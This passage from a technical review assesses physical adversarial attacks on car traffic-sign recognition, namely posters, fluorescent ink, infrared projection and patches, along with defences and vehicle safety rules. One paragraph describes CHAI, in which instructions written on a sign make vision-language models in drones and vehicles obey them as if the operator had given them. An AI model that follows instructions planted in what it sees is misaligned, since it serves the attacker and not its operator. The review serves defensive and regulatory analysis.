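While looking for the cause of the low success rate, Wang and colleagues showed the cars a stop sign for one second, hid it, and waited 60 seconds. Three of the four still had the sign in memory. The researchers call this spatial memorization, meaning that the car stores the sign's type and position until it has driven past.

The tracker described earlier would have dropped the sign after two seconds. Against a system with spatial memory, a hiding attack has to work from the moment the sign comes into range.

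To calculate the effect, Wang and colleagues divide the approach into short segments. Each is as long as the distance the car covers in the minimum time it needs to memorise a sign. Let $h_i$ be the probability that a hiding attack works in segment $i$, and $a_i$ the probability that an appearing attack does. If the segments are independent, the probabilities for the whole approach are

$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} h_i, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - a_i)$$

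Suppose the car needs 0.2 seconds to memorise a sign and can detect it from 40 metres. At 50 km/h, the approach has 14 segments. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time in each segment succeeds in 23% of approaches, while an appearing attack that works 5% of the time succeeds in 51%. At 25 km/h there are 28 segments, and the hiding attack succeeds in 5% of approaches and the appearing attack in 76%. Slowing down when in doubt, which looked attractive for stop signs in the simulated examples, therefore gives a car with this memory more chances both to find a hidden sign and to accept a false one.

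The segments are not independent, because the same pattern tends to cause the same mistake in frame after frame. If the mistakes always occurred together, the hiding attack would succeed in 90% of approaches and the appearing attack in 5%. The true figures lie between these and the ones above.

Wang and colleagues also give an example that does not assume independence. An attack that always fails in one half of the car's approach to the sign and always works in the other has an average success rate of 50% per frame. Because the car memorises a sign once it detects it, a hiding attack with this pattern never fools the car, while an appearing attack always does.

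Most of the attack studies report this kind of average. When Wang and colleagues recalculated published results with the memory included, the success rate of attacks on fully known detectors fell from about 56% to about 7%. Hiding attacks transferred to other detectors succeeded in about 13% of cases. One design improvement that had seemed to raise the success rate by more than 20 percentage points raised it by about 1. These recalculated figures come from academic detectors with an assumed memory, but they are much closer to the road results.

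### How far the memory is a belief

Like a posterior, the memory carries evidence from earlier frames forward, which is sensible because signs don't move. But it doesn't fall when later frames show no sign, as a posterior would.

In the stop-sign example from the section on decision theory, the classifier detects 98% of untouched stop signs and falsely detects one at 1% of places without one. The map prior is 5%, and the car brakes if the probability of a stop sign exceeds 1%. One detection raises that probability to 84%. If the next two frames show no sign and the software treats all frames as independent, the probability drops to 0.2%. A belief-based car would then drive on, while a car with spatial memory would still have the sign in memory.

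The memory gives the better decision if real signs sometimes disappear from view for good, for instance behind a lorry. Let $q$ be the probability that this happens after the first report. After ten frames without a sign, the odds of a stop sign are then

$$5.2 \times \frac{q + (1-q) \times 0.02^{10}}{0.99^{10}} \approx 5.7\,q$$

With $q$ at 1%, the probability is still about 5%, so the car should brake. It should brake whenever more than about 1 in 560 real signs disappears like this. An engineer who models such blockages properly would therefore end up with something close to spatial memory for a stop sign in town.

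If the map puts the chance of a stop sign on an open road at 1 in 10,000, a single detection raises it to about 1%, and ten frames without a sign bring it back to about 0.01%. A belief-based car would ignore the detection by then, but a fixed memory keeps the sign regardless of what the map shows, and treats a doubtful detection the same as a clear one.

Nobody outside the companies can check whether the memory relies on a calibrated probability. The dashboard shows a sign or no sign, but not a probability, though the software may use internal scores without displaying them.

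The memory also changes the proof that a worst-case defence needs. A proof that the detector finds the sign at one moment of the approach is enough against hiding attacks, because the car then remembers the sign. Against appearing attacks, the proof has to cover every moment at which the car could memorise a false sign.

### A false sign that production cars accepted

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* tests an appearing attack on production cars. The attack, DiffSign, uses a text-to-image model to draw a picture that looks like an advertisement or graffiti but that a detector labels as a sign. The attacker describes the sign in words but replaces a feature that people rely on, such as the word "STOP", with something harmless, such as a painted ghost. DiffSign then adjusts the picture until the detector labels it as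 a sign with high confidence. This took 27 minutes on one graphics card.

The researchers printed the pictures as 60 cm posters and drove two cars from leading brands past them on a sunny afternoon, ten times per scenario. The poster was either in front of the car or off to the side. After each run, they moved the car away to clear its memory. The cars displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "children crossing" warning in 97% of the runs.

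That contrasts sharply with the 28 failed combinations in the hiding tests, as the memory calculation predicts. But the two studies used different patterns and signs, and possibly different cars, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to memory. DiffSign also produces unusually strong patterns. In outdoor tests with a public detector, its speed-limit posters worked in at least 96% of frames by day and by night. The stop-sign poster worked in 85% of frames in sunshine and 48% at night, which would still be enough to fool a car that accepts a sign after detecting it once.

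Early detection also matters if the aim is to make the car stop. In a driving simulator, the DiffSign poster caused a needless stop in all ten runs, while three older patterns caused none. The researchers attributed this to the detector recognising their poster from much farther away, whereas an older pattern took effect too late for the car to react. No test measured whether the production cars would have braked.

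A belief-based policy that uses a map can still brake for a false stop sign. Suppose the camera system clearly detects a stop sign, in frame after frame, where the map has none. Either the sign is real and missing from the map, or it is false. If the detector's confidence is the same in both cases, the posterior depends only on how common each case is relative to the other. With a loss of 99 for running a stop sign and 1 for a needless stop, the car should brake unless false signs outnumber unmapped real ones by more than 99 to 1. An attacker can therefore exploit the high loss assigned to running a stop sign, as long as few other people do the same. On a motorway a needless stop is much more dangerous, so the threshold ratio would be lower.

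### Ink that shows only under a lamp

In *The Fluorescent Veil*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2025) paint the sign with fluorescent ink, which is transparent until lit by an ultraviolet lamp. The attacker can switch on the lamp as one particular car approaches and switch it off afterwards, so other drivers see a normal sign, whereas a poster is visible to everyone.

An earlier version of the work, *ITPATCH* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024), describes the test conditions in detail. The researchers placed the lamp 2 metres from the sign and filmed with the dashcam of a Tesla Model Y on a closed road. They then ran public detectors and classifiers on the video, so the test did not involve Tesla's own sign recognition. The table gives the range of success rates across these models.

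| Light on the sign | False sign appears | Real sign hidden | Sign misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 lux | 98–99% | 88–92% | 99–100% |
| 1,000 lux | 88–95% | 65–69% | 92–94% |
| 3,000 lux | 83–90% | 26–31% | 75–84% |

The widely quoted success rate of 98.31% is for a false sign at 200 lux, the light level of dusk or street lighting. Yuan and colleagues write that false signs also work in clear daylight, but their measurements stop at 3,000 lux. The DiffSign paper reports about 7,000 lux on a cloudy day and 18,000 in sunshine, so the ink remains untested in anything like normal daylight. Increasing the speed from 0 to 15 km/h also lowered the false sign's success rate, from 98% to 83% on one detector and from 91% to 77% on the other.

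These rates are per frame, so they are a poor guide to how the attack would work against a car with spatial memory. In the better of the two hiding results at 200 lux, the attack hid the sign in 92% of frames. At that rate, with the 14 independent segments from the example above, it would hide the sign for a whole approach about 29% of the time. At 3,000 lux it would practically never do so. In the test that targeted a single car, the attack failed at the start of the approach, when the car was far from the sign. With spatial memory, a correct reading at that point could have been enough to defeat the attack.

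### Infrared light and the missing filter

In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2026), Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues use near-infrared light, which people can't see. They print a pattern of small squares on transparent film and put it in front of an infrared flashlight, which projects the pattern onto the sign. The equipment costs less than $50, takes tens of seconds to set up, and fits into a box that an attacker could hide behind a bush. The attacker can choose which wrong label the model gives, for example making it read a stop sign as a speed limit, whereas earlier infrared attacks could only cause some wrong label. The researchers report success rates of up to 100% across various distances, angles and lighting conditions, including from a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h.

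The attacker needs to see the target classifier's output probabilities while designing the pattern, perhaps through a debug interface, since a dashboard doesn't normally show them. The attack also depends on a camera without an infrared filter, and the two light-based studies disagree about how common such cameras are. Yuan and colleagues cite manufacturers and research organisations as saying that most commercial cameras have these filters, which would make infrared attacks easy to block. According to Zimmer and colleagues, many modern vehicles, such as the Tesla Model 3, lack them because filters cost money and make it harder to see in low light. Both could be right if car cameras differ from commercial cameras in general. Whether car cameras have filters matters more than any of the success rates, because a filter would stop the attack without any change to the software.

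Zimmer and colleagues assume that the car relies on its cameras alone. They add that an accurate map would not necessarily help, since a car that reads a 20 km/h sign where the map lists 80 will probably brake anyway. They report no test of this, but it is consistent with the calculation for false stop signs.

### Patches on a small test car

*Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection* (D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) reports a less dramatic result. The researchers stuck printed patches on a stop sign and tested them with a Quanser QCar, a small research vehicle with a detector running on board. An image generator produced the patches, starting from pictures of a peacock, a dog and a bear, so that they would look more natural than the usual coloured noise. The researchers also trained the detector on backgrounds from the car's own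 camera, which removes one common reason why laboratory results don't hold outside the laboratory.

The car stood still for 15 seconds at each of five distances while the detector output its confidence that there was a stop sign. The table gives the change that the largest patches caused, averaged over three positions on the sign. The column for natural-looking patches covers all three pictures.

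| Distance | Confidence, clean sign | Change, natural-looking patches | Change, plain white square | Change, plain black square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.78 | −0.32 to −0.36 | −0.27 | −0.23 |
| 0.38 m | 0.71 | −0.29 to −0.31 | −0.24 | −0.26 |
| 0.45 m | 0.85 | −0.04 to −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| 0.60 m | 0.79 | −0.04 to −0.11 | −0.06 | −0.15 |
| 0.90 m | 0.90 | 0.00 to −0.01 | −0.09 | −0.02 |

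At the two shortest distances, the optimised patches impaired the detector somewhat more than blank squares of the same size. Farther away, the black or the white square often impaired it as much or more. Part of the measured effect therefore comes from simply covering the sign. Studies that don't test a blank sticker can't separate this from the effect of the pattern, which may be smaller than the success rate suggests.

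The natural-looking patches would also take effect too late to fool an approaching car with spatial memory. At 0.90 metres the detector was as confident with them as without them, so the car would have stored the sign before the patches began to work. D'Urso and colleagues plan to test braking on a moving car next.

### Which defences were up against these attacks

Three of the four studies tested defences; D'Urso and colleagues did not. The DiffSign results show most clearly how a defence can make the detector miss genuine signs. Five standard ways of cleaning up the picture, such as compression and blurring, at best reduced the attack's success. The researchers then tried three programs that look for suspicious patches and remove them. With NAPGuard, the attack still worked 83% of the time, and the detector still found 97% of genuine signs. SAC reduced the attack's success rate to 58% and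 NutNet reduced it to 44%, but with NutNet the detector found only 4% of genuine signs.

A fourth program, ContraNet, checks whether the label fits the meaning of the picture. It caught the false signs without text and missed those with text, even where people could not read the text. This fits a separate experiment with 100 people, in which only 19% of viewers recognised the false stop signs as stop signs when the researchers left out the word. The detector did so in 82% of cases. The researchers suggest training detectors to give more weight to text, because an attacker would then have to write "STOP" on the poster, and people would notice. For a belief-based system, text would be useful evidence in addition to shape and colour, which these patterns already imitate.

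Yuan and colleagues report that their attack "bypasses" five defences with a success rate of at least 96.72%. They used digital pictures to test smoothing, compression, random changes to the input, adversarial training and a version of dropout. The claim is weaker than it sounds because the models with dropout classified fewer than 60% of normal signs correctly, too few for practical use even without an attack. The paper counts an attack as successful only if the model reads the unlit sign correctly, which should limit the success rate for these models to 60%. The researchers probably left misread signs out of the count. They propose detailed maps as a possible defence but did not test them.

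Zimmer and colleagues report that existing defences did little against infrared patterns, and that their own detector for such patterns reached an F1 score of up to 99%. This score combines the share of attacks that the detector finds with the share of its alarms that are genuine, so it depends on how common attacks are in the test. If a detector finds 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of clean signs, 99% of its alarms are genuine when half the signs carry an attack, but only about 1% are genuine when one sign in 10,000 does. A car that passes 50 signs a day would then have a false alarm about every two days, which is too often to make an emergency stop each time. A belief-based policy would treat the alarm as one more piece of evidence.

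### Outside the certificates, with one partial exception

The masking defences certify pictures against a patch that fits inside one mask, as the patches on the small test car do. But these patches are too big for the sign certificates described earlier, which cover patches of 2.4% of a cropped sign picture. The largest filled about 14% of the whole camera image at the closest distance. ObjectSeeker, the defence for detectors, can be used without knowing the patch size, so it would be the natural one to try, but nobody has reported testing it on these patches.

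The fluorescent circle in the outdoor tests of distance and angle was 28 cm across on a 60 cm sign, about three times as wide as the sticker that the sign certificates allow for. The ultraviolet lamp also brightens the rest of the sign, and no single mask can undo that. Infrared patterns fit the certificates' assumption of a small sticker even less, because the light changes the colour of the sign everywhere except under the printed squares.

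Randomized smoothing doesn't cover the light-based attacks either, because the changes are too large. In the digital tests of the ink, a circle with a radius of 7 pixels covered about 154 pixels of a 32-pixel-wide picture. If it changes each colour value by 0.3 on average, the total change is about 6.4, five times the radius of 1.23 from the smoothing example. Infrared light that shifts only the red values, by a tenth of their range, still produces a change of 3.2. (Yuan and colleagues explain the failure of smoothing by saying that their ink doesn't add random noise. The size of the change is a better explanation, because the guarantee covers any kind of change below the radius.)

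DiffSign falls outside the certified defences' guarantees for a different reason. The certified classifiers have to choose among real signs, so they can't give the correct answer for a poster of a ghost, which is that there is no sign. ObjectSeeker's guarantee covers only attacks that hide objects. A certificate against appearing attacks would have to show that no picture an attacker could print on a billboard would make the detector report a sign, and a billboard allows far more pictures than one sticker does.

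### Projected phantoms and signs that give orders

In a 2020 forerunner of the light-based attacks, Nassi and co-authors showed that commercial driver-assistance systems reacted to "phantoms", pictures of signs or people projected onto a surface or shown briefly on a digital billboard. Their defence used separate small networks to assess the sign's brightness, surface, surroundings and depth, and a further network to combine the results. This is similar to the pipeline of Gürel and colleagues and works for the same reason, since a projection that reproduces the face of a sign correctly will usually have the wrong surface or depth. A printed DiffSign poster would be harder to detect, because it is a real object with an ordinary surface in ordinary light. Its surroundings would be the main cue of the four that could reveal it.

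Newer driving systems that read text can be attacked more simply, with written instructions. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes such an attack on vision-language models, which take in pictures and text together and can reason about both. The attacker puts an instruction on a sign in the scene, using a program to find the most effective wording, and the model follows it as if it came from its operator. The researchers tested the attack on models for emergency drone landing, tracking objects from the air and driving, and on a real robotic vehicle, but not on a production car. They report that it consistently did better than earlier attacks. It is a problem for both kinds of defence because the model reads the sign correctly, so the car would do the wrong thing even with a valid certificate for the label and an accurate posterior for the wording. The attack also complicates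 the suggestion that detectors should rely more on text.

### Braking when nobody has attacked

Cars already brake for things that aren't there. In February 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars after receiving 354 complaints of unexpected braking in nine months. That is roughly one complaint for every 1,200 cars, but it is a poor estimate of how often the braking happened, since most drivers never complain and nobody had verified each report. The complaints were about driver assistance in general, not traffic signs. Still, they show that needless braking can lead a regulator to investigate a carmaker even without an attacker, so a defence that causes more of it would have to prevent a good deal of harm to be worthwhile.

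The harm a defence can prevent depends on the attack prior, the chance that somebody attacks a sign, which the experiments don't measure. A success rate of 97% is the chance that an attack works once somebody has put up the poster. Road authorities could roughly estimate how common sticker and paint attacks are by counting altered signs during routine inspections. They would need an ultraviolet lamp to find fluorescent ink, and they would miss infrared flashlight attacks, which leave no mark on the sign.

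## What vehicle safety standards and approval rules require

As of October 2026, approval rules don't require worst-case guarantees against adversarial attacks. If they did, carmakers would have to use certified defences however much these reduced accuracy or affected braking, and nobody would need to estimate how often people tamper with signs. Some clauses do set limits for every case of a certain kind, but the cases are traffic situations, such as a car cutting in, and authorities check them with a limited number of tests.

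A standard or rule can make four kinds of demand. A bound is a result that must hold in every case within stated conditions, as a certificate does. A statistical rate limits how often something may go wrong, for example deaths per hour of driving. A fixed test is a manoeuvre that the car passes or fails. A process requirement concerns the manufacturer's work, such as analysing hazards, documenting its reasoning and monitoring cars after sale.

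### Voluntary standards

ISO 26262 is the car industry's main standard for faults in electronics and software. ISO 21448 covers hazards from systems that work as designed but don't perform well enough, such as a sign reader that fails in low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity. UL 4600, an American standard, describes how to build a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe enough. IEEE 2846 covers assumptions about how other road users move. ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes how to assess neural networks with formal methods, which use mathematical proofs. All seven are voluntary, although a law or contract can refer to them.

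| Standard | Kind of demand | Does it cover a sticker on a sign? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Process, plus statistical rates for hardware faults | No, because nothing in the car is faulty |
| ISO 21448 | Process that ends in a judgement on residual risk | Covers misread signs but leaves out cybersecurity |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Process and a safety argument for the AI parts | Only as part of the network's general robustness |
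| ISO/SAE 21434 | Process that rates each attack's feasibility and harm | If the manufacturer's threat analysis includes it |
| UL 4600 | Process, with a safety case as the result | If the safety case identifies it as a hazard |
| IEEE 2846 | Process: which assumptions about traffic a safety model needs | No |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Method for proving bounds, with no duty to prove any | If the analyst puts it in the set of changes to examine |

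The failure-rate targets in ISO 26262 apply to hardware that breaks at random. For the most critical functions, the target is less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Engineers can justify this target because electronic parts fail at fairly steady rates, which they can measure in advance.

Under ISO 21448, engineers list situations that could cause a misreading, test the known ones, search for unknown ones, and continue until the residual risk meets a criterion that the manufacturer has set and justified. The standard leaves cybersecurity threats to other documents. A sign altered with stickers is therefore hard to classify, because misreading a sign is a typical performance problem but here someone has caused it on purpose.

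ISO/SAE 21434 covers deliberate attacks, but mainly those on the car's own electronics. Analysts can rate an attack's feasibility by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment it requires. They combine this rating with the severity of the harm, and the manufacturer then avoids, reduces, shares or accepts the risk. The rating takes the place of a prior probability of attack, but it measures difficulty, which is an imperfect guide to likelihood because many easy crimes are rare.

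ISO/IEC 24029-2 is the only one of the seven that is mainly about proofs. It explains how to specify and check a robustness property, but it lets the analyst choose which input changes to cover and sets no minimum result. It was written for neural networks in general, so a carmaker could follow it to certify a network against tiny pixel changes without learning how the network handles stickers.

### Binding rules

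In the European Union and many other markets, an authority must approve a vehicle type before anyone can sell it. Many of the requirements come from United Nations regulations under a 1958 agreement. These regulations bind the countries that apply them, as the law firm Covington explains in *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (Inside Global Tech, 2026). UN Regulation 155 covers cybersecurity, 157 covers automated lane keeping, and 171 covers driver assistance that steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision. Another regulation, provisionally numbered 185, will cover automated driving in general. The EU adds its own rules for driverless vehicles, speed assistance and emergency lane keeping.

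| Rule | Status in October 2026 | Kind of demand |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Binding where applied | Process |
| UN Regulation 157 | Binding where applied | Bounds on traffic situations, fixed tests, process |
| UN Regulation 171 | Binding where applied | Process, fixed tests, monitoring |
| UN Regulation 185 | Not yet in force | Process, with a safety case |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, driverless vehicles | Binding | All four, but the statistical rate is only indicative |
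| EU Regulation 2021/1958, speed assistance | Binding | Statistical rate and fixed tests |
| EU Regulation 2021/646, emergency lane keeping | Binding | Fixed tests |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding, but not directly on vehicles | Process |
| US standard 127, emergency braking | Adopted in 2024, with years to comply | Fixed tests |
| China's GB 44495, cybersecurity | Binding | Process and fixed tests |

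Regulation 155 requires an "exhaustive" risk assessment for each vehicle type, but the manufacturer only has to protect the car in proportion to the risks found, not against the worst case. The regulation's list of threats includes forged satellite-positioning messages, which covers the take-over attack on Baidu's position filter. The list doesn't include altered road signs, but a manufacturer can still include them in its assessment, and an authority can ask why they are missing.

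The EU rule on speed assistance comes closest to a direct test of sign recognition. The system has to indicate the correct speed limit for roughly 90% of the distance on a long test drive. If one speed-limit sign in a thousand carried an adversarial sticker that always fooled the system, the result would fall by only about a tenth of a percentage point, far too little to notice.

A certified defence could make this test harder to pass. Suppose the rest of the system, such as finding and cropping the sign, works 95% of the time. With the undefended sign classifier from the German experiment, which was right on 99.2% of clean pictures, the complete system would be right about 94% of the time and pass. With mask-aware training and PatchCleanser, the classifier was right on 93.7%, so the complete system would be right about 89% of the time and fail. This comparison is rough, because real systems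 can use maps to make up the difference and a share of pictures is not the same measure as a share of distance. Still, the only binding rate for reading speed limits applies to ordinary roads, and a defence that lowers accuracy there makes that rate harder to meet.

In the emergency lane-keeping tests, the car drifts gently towards a clearly visible marking, and the system has to correct the drift before the car is more than about 0.3 metres over the line. A lane detector that follows a dirty-road pattern could pass all these tests, because the test track has no such pattern.

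### A car cuts in at 20 metres a second

*UN Regulation No. 157* covers systems that keep a car in its lane without constant driver supervision. It took effect in January 2021, and the treaty record of the United Nations (2020) lists 57 parties. Its rule for vehicles that cut in comes closest to the kind of guarantee that designers of worst-case defences want.

According to the text in the legal database Lexploria, the rule applies if the vehicle cutting in is slower and keeps its speed, and if its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The automated car then has to avoid a collision whenever the time to collision exceeds a threshold. This time is the gap divided by the speed difference $v_{\text{rel}}$ at the moment the other vehicle enters the lane:

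$$\text{TTC} > \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s}$$

For a speed difference of 20 m/s, the threshold is

$$\frac{20}{12} + 0.35 \approx 2.02\ \text{seconds}$$

which corresponds to a gap of about 40 metres. Braking at 6 m/s² takes up 33 of them, and the car covers the other 7 before the brakes take full effect. If the gap is only 30 metres, a collision is permissible, although the system still has to limit the harm.

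The EU's rule for driverless vehicles uses a similar formula but assumes the brakes respond slightly faster. It allows 0.1 seconds to start braking and 0.3 seconds to reach full force, and counts half of the 0.3 seconds as lost. This gives a threshold of about 1.92 seconds, or 38 metres.

Both rules cover every cut-in that meets the conditions, so they are bounds. Neither exempts a van with an adversarial patch on its rear doors, because "visible" describes the van, not the detector's output. If the patch delayed detection by one second at the 40-metre threshold, the car would lose 20 metres of braking distance and hit the van with a speed difference of about 56 km/h. Read literally, the rule forbids this crash. But authorities that test cut-ins use ordinary vehicles, so a car can be approved without anyone having tried a patch. The bound covers speeds and distances, and the evidence that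 a car meets it depends on cameras and other sensors working normally.

### Driverless vehicles in the EU

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies to vehicles that drive themselves in a fixed area, on a fixed route or in a car park. Of these rules, it alone has a numerical risk limit that resembles a target for the whole car. A footnote gives $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, as an "indicative" level that could be acceptable for bringing such vehicles to market. Manufacturers may use other metrics if they show that there is no unreasonable risk. The target of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues was a hundred times stricter.

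The regulation defines unreasonable risk by comparison with a manually driven vehicle in a similar service. The manufacturer has to make this comparison for the overall risk and for each safety-relevant scenario. The analysis has to cover rain, low sun and missed detections, and the vehicle has to respond correctly to traffic signs and road markings. The authority verifies the reasoning and test results through spot checks, track tests and drives in real traffic. If satisfied, it deems the residual risk acceptable. A worst-case guarantee for images would leave no residual risk from attacks in its threat model, so the provision for accepting residual risk would be unnecessary for those attacks.

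Three items in the required hazard analysis could apply to a stickered sign: misunderstanding the vehicle's surroundings, intentional tampering with the driving system, and cybersecurity threats. The tampering item fits badly because putting a sticker on a sign doesn't touch the driving system. The cybersecurity item refers to Regulation 155, whose list doesn't include road signs. The item on misunderstanding the surroundings fits best, but it also covers fog and unusual junctions, so an analysis could address it at length without mentioning attackers.

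Other clauses limit what a cautious defence may do. When the system can no longer drive safely, it should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², except after a severe failure, and stop in the safest possible place. It should also avoid disrupting traffic. The defence LD³ brakes at the permitted rate but stops in its lane, which is often not the safest place. A car that made an emergency stop for every doubtful sign would have trouble meeting these requirements.

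The strictest requirement is in an amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). It requires automated valet parking to avoid "all collisions" with road users and obstacles that cut in, cross or stand in the car's path, and it removes the exceptions that apply to other driverless vehicles. No car can meet this requirement at every speed. With the braking assumed in the cut-in formula, a car needs about 8 metres to stop from 30 km/h, the maximum for valet parking, but a child could step out from behind a pillar 2 metres away. From 10 km/h the car needs only 1.3 metres. In practice, the car therefore has to drive slowly wherever it can't see far, much like the fallback of slowing down for a doubtful stop sign.

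The authority again relies on tests and sets the pass and fail criteria. Testers place the smallest relevant object (the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect) in up to eight positions, such as behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp. The manufacturer specifies the object's size. The word "all" therefore covers many parking manoeuvres but no stated set of images, so turning the clause into a certificate would require adding a threat model.

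### The new UN regulation

The UN forum for vehicle rules adopted the regulation on automated driving in June 2026. The official notice, dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. François Guichard, the forum's secretary for automated vehicles, also named January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. UN News (2026), however, reported that the regulation would enter into force in roughly one month.

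The regulation depends less on fixed limits than the EU's rule does. According to session notes in the vehicle-rules database GlobalAutoRegs (*Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026), Japan's co-chair of the drafting group described the text as relying more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, also contrasts the safety case with a single performance figure.

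Manufacturers have to show that the system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. This standard is demanding for attacked signs, because a careful human would read almost every stickered stop sign correctly. If an authority decides to examine attacked signs, a car that often misreads them fails the comparison. Even PatchCleanser's best certified accuracy on German signs would be much too low to show that the car matches a human.

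Much therefore depends on whether an attack is "reasonably foreseeable", a phrase that recurs in these texts. In May 2026 Britain proposed clarifying Regulation 157 so that an active system must not cause "reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026). After a decade of published experiments, a manufacturer can hardly call stickers on signs unforeseeable. It is less clear whether a resulting crash would count as preventable. That depends partly on the state of the art, so a good certified defence could oblige manufacturers to withstand attacks that they can now call unavoidable.

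Guidance on how to interpret the regulation was still under review in September. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE, an engineering association, proposed that the guidance count a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity supports this. That test suits ordinary failures, but applying it to attacks again requires an attack prior.

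### A law that names adversarial examples

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is unusual in explicitly addressing adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. It requires makers of high-risk AI systems to take measures against them where appropriate, but it doesn't specify a threat model or a minimum level of robustness. A manufacturer could respond with adversarial training, a certified defence or a detector for suspicious patches.

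The article affects cars only indirectly. The Act is the one European law that names adversarial attacks, but it does not currently require carmakers to address them. Article 2 exempts products under the EU's vehicle approval laws from most of the Act. Other articles require the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes future vehicle rules about AI safety components. The stated reasons for the amendment on valet parking are technical progress in parking systems and alignment with the UN's work, and the amendment does not cite the AI Act.

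### The United States and China

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a recall if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. According to Inside Global Tech, no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force in May 2026. The United States supported the global technical regulation, the counterpart of the new UN regulation under a separate 1998 agreement, but that regulation is a template that each country has to turn into law itself.

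The federal standard for automatic emergency braking, number 127, bears on perception. As published in 2024, it requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian in a series of track tests. It also includes two tests for needless braking, in which the car drives over a steel plate and between two parked cars. The system may not add more than 0.25 g of braking, about 2.5 m/s², in either test. None of the studies of defences in simulated drives counted needless stops. But the standard's two harmless scenes give little evidence of how often a car brakes needlessly in traffic, and they include no signs.

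China's cybersecurity standard GB 44495 has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. It requires an audit of the manufacturer's security management, similar to the one in Regulation 155, and technical tests of the car's connections, data and software. In 2025 the industry ministry also published draft binding rules for driver assistance, with fixed tests on tracks and roads. Again, neither set of tests covers an altered sign, because the security tests target the car's electronics and the driving tests use genuine signs.

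### Why attacks have no stable frequency

A statistical limit suits hazards that occur about equally often from one year to the next. Weather records show how common fog is, and fog doesn't become more common when a car turns out to handle it badly. Attacks may do exactly that. The deaths they cause per hour of driving are

$$r = f \times s \times d$$

where $f$ is the number of attacked signs that a car meets per hour, $s$ is the chance that the attack works, and $d$ is the chance that a successful attack kills somebody.

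Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car meets one attacked sign in 100,000 hours, that crude stickers work 10% of the time, and that 1 successful attack in 100 is fatal. Then $r$ is $10^{-8}$, a tenth of the EU's indicative limit. Suppose somebody then publishes a pattern that works 90% of the time against this model of car, and 100 times as many people attack signs. $r$ rises to $9 \times 10^{-6}$, 90 times the limit, even though the car, its software and its approval have not changed.

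Driving records can't rule this out. To show with 95% confidence that the death rate is below $10^{-7}$ per hour, a fleet has to drive about 30 million hours without a death. The EU lets a manufacturer register at most 1,500 vehicles per year of a driverless type in small series. A fleet of that size would need about five and a half years at ten hours a day per vehicle. The calculation also assumes that future hours resemble past ones, which can stop being true as soon as someone posts an attack online. Because all cars of one type run the same software, a pattern that fools one of them probably fools the rest.

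A frequency estimate is reasonable for tampering that has nothing to do with the car's software. Insurers set prices for theft and vandalism, which are also deliberate, and the amount of ordinary graffiti on road signs probably varies little from year to year. But a frequency estimate fails for patterns optimised against a particular car, because their number depends on how well they work and how easy they are to copy.

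An upper bound on how often attacks occur would be enough, as with gamma-minimax, but it would have to be extremely low. If attacks may account for a tenth of the indicative limit and succeed 90% of the time, a car may meet at most one attacked sign in 900,000 hours, or one in 45 million signs at 50 signs an hour. Roadside inspections could not confirm a rate that low, though a fleet that reported suspicious signs might come closer.

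Hamon and Junklewitz carried out something close to a feasibility rating, which does not use frequencies. They note that a lack of useful metrics and test data often rules out a numerical analysis of cybersecurity risk. The patch attack they rebuilt worked in 70% of simulated views in their baseline test, but in only 7 to 18% once they combined errors in applying the patch with changes in perspective, brightness and colour. In the laboratory, a small change in camera angle could determine whether it worked. Although they had expertise in both AI and security, they could not set up a reliable procedure for producing robust patches in the time they had, and they concluded that this difficulty should lower the threat assessment.

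That rating was fair for one attack in 2023. Since then, DiffSign posters have fooled two production cars, and the infrared attack has shown that the equipment can be cheap. A manufacturer that had rated sign attacks as barely feasible would have had to revise its rating within a few years, while cars with the old software were still on the road. Regulation 155 provides for such changes by requiring manufacturers to monitor new threats and report to the authority at least once a year.

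The EU's scenario-by-scenario comparison also avoids the need to know how often attacks occur. If "stop sign with stickers" is on the list of safety-relevant scenarios, the car has to handle it as well as a human driver would, however rare such signs are. The attack prior then affects only which scenarios go on the list. Deciding whether an attack is plausible enough to test is much easier than estimating its frequency to within a factor of ten.

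### Process or proof

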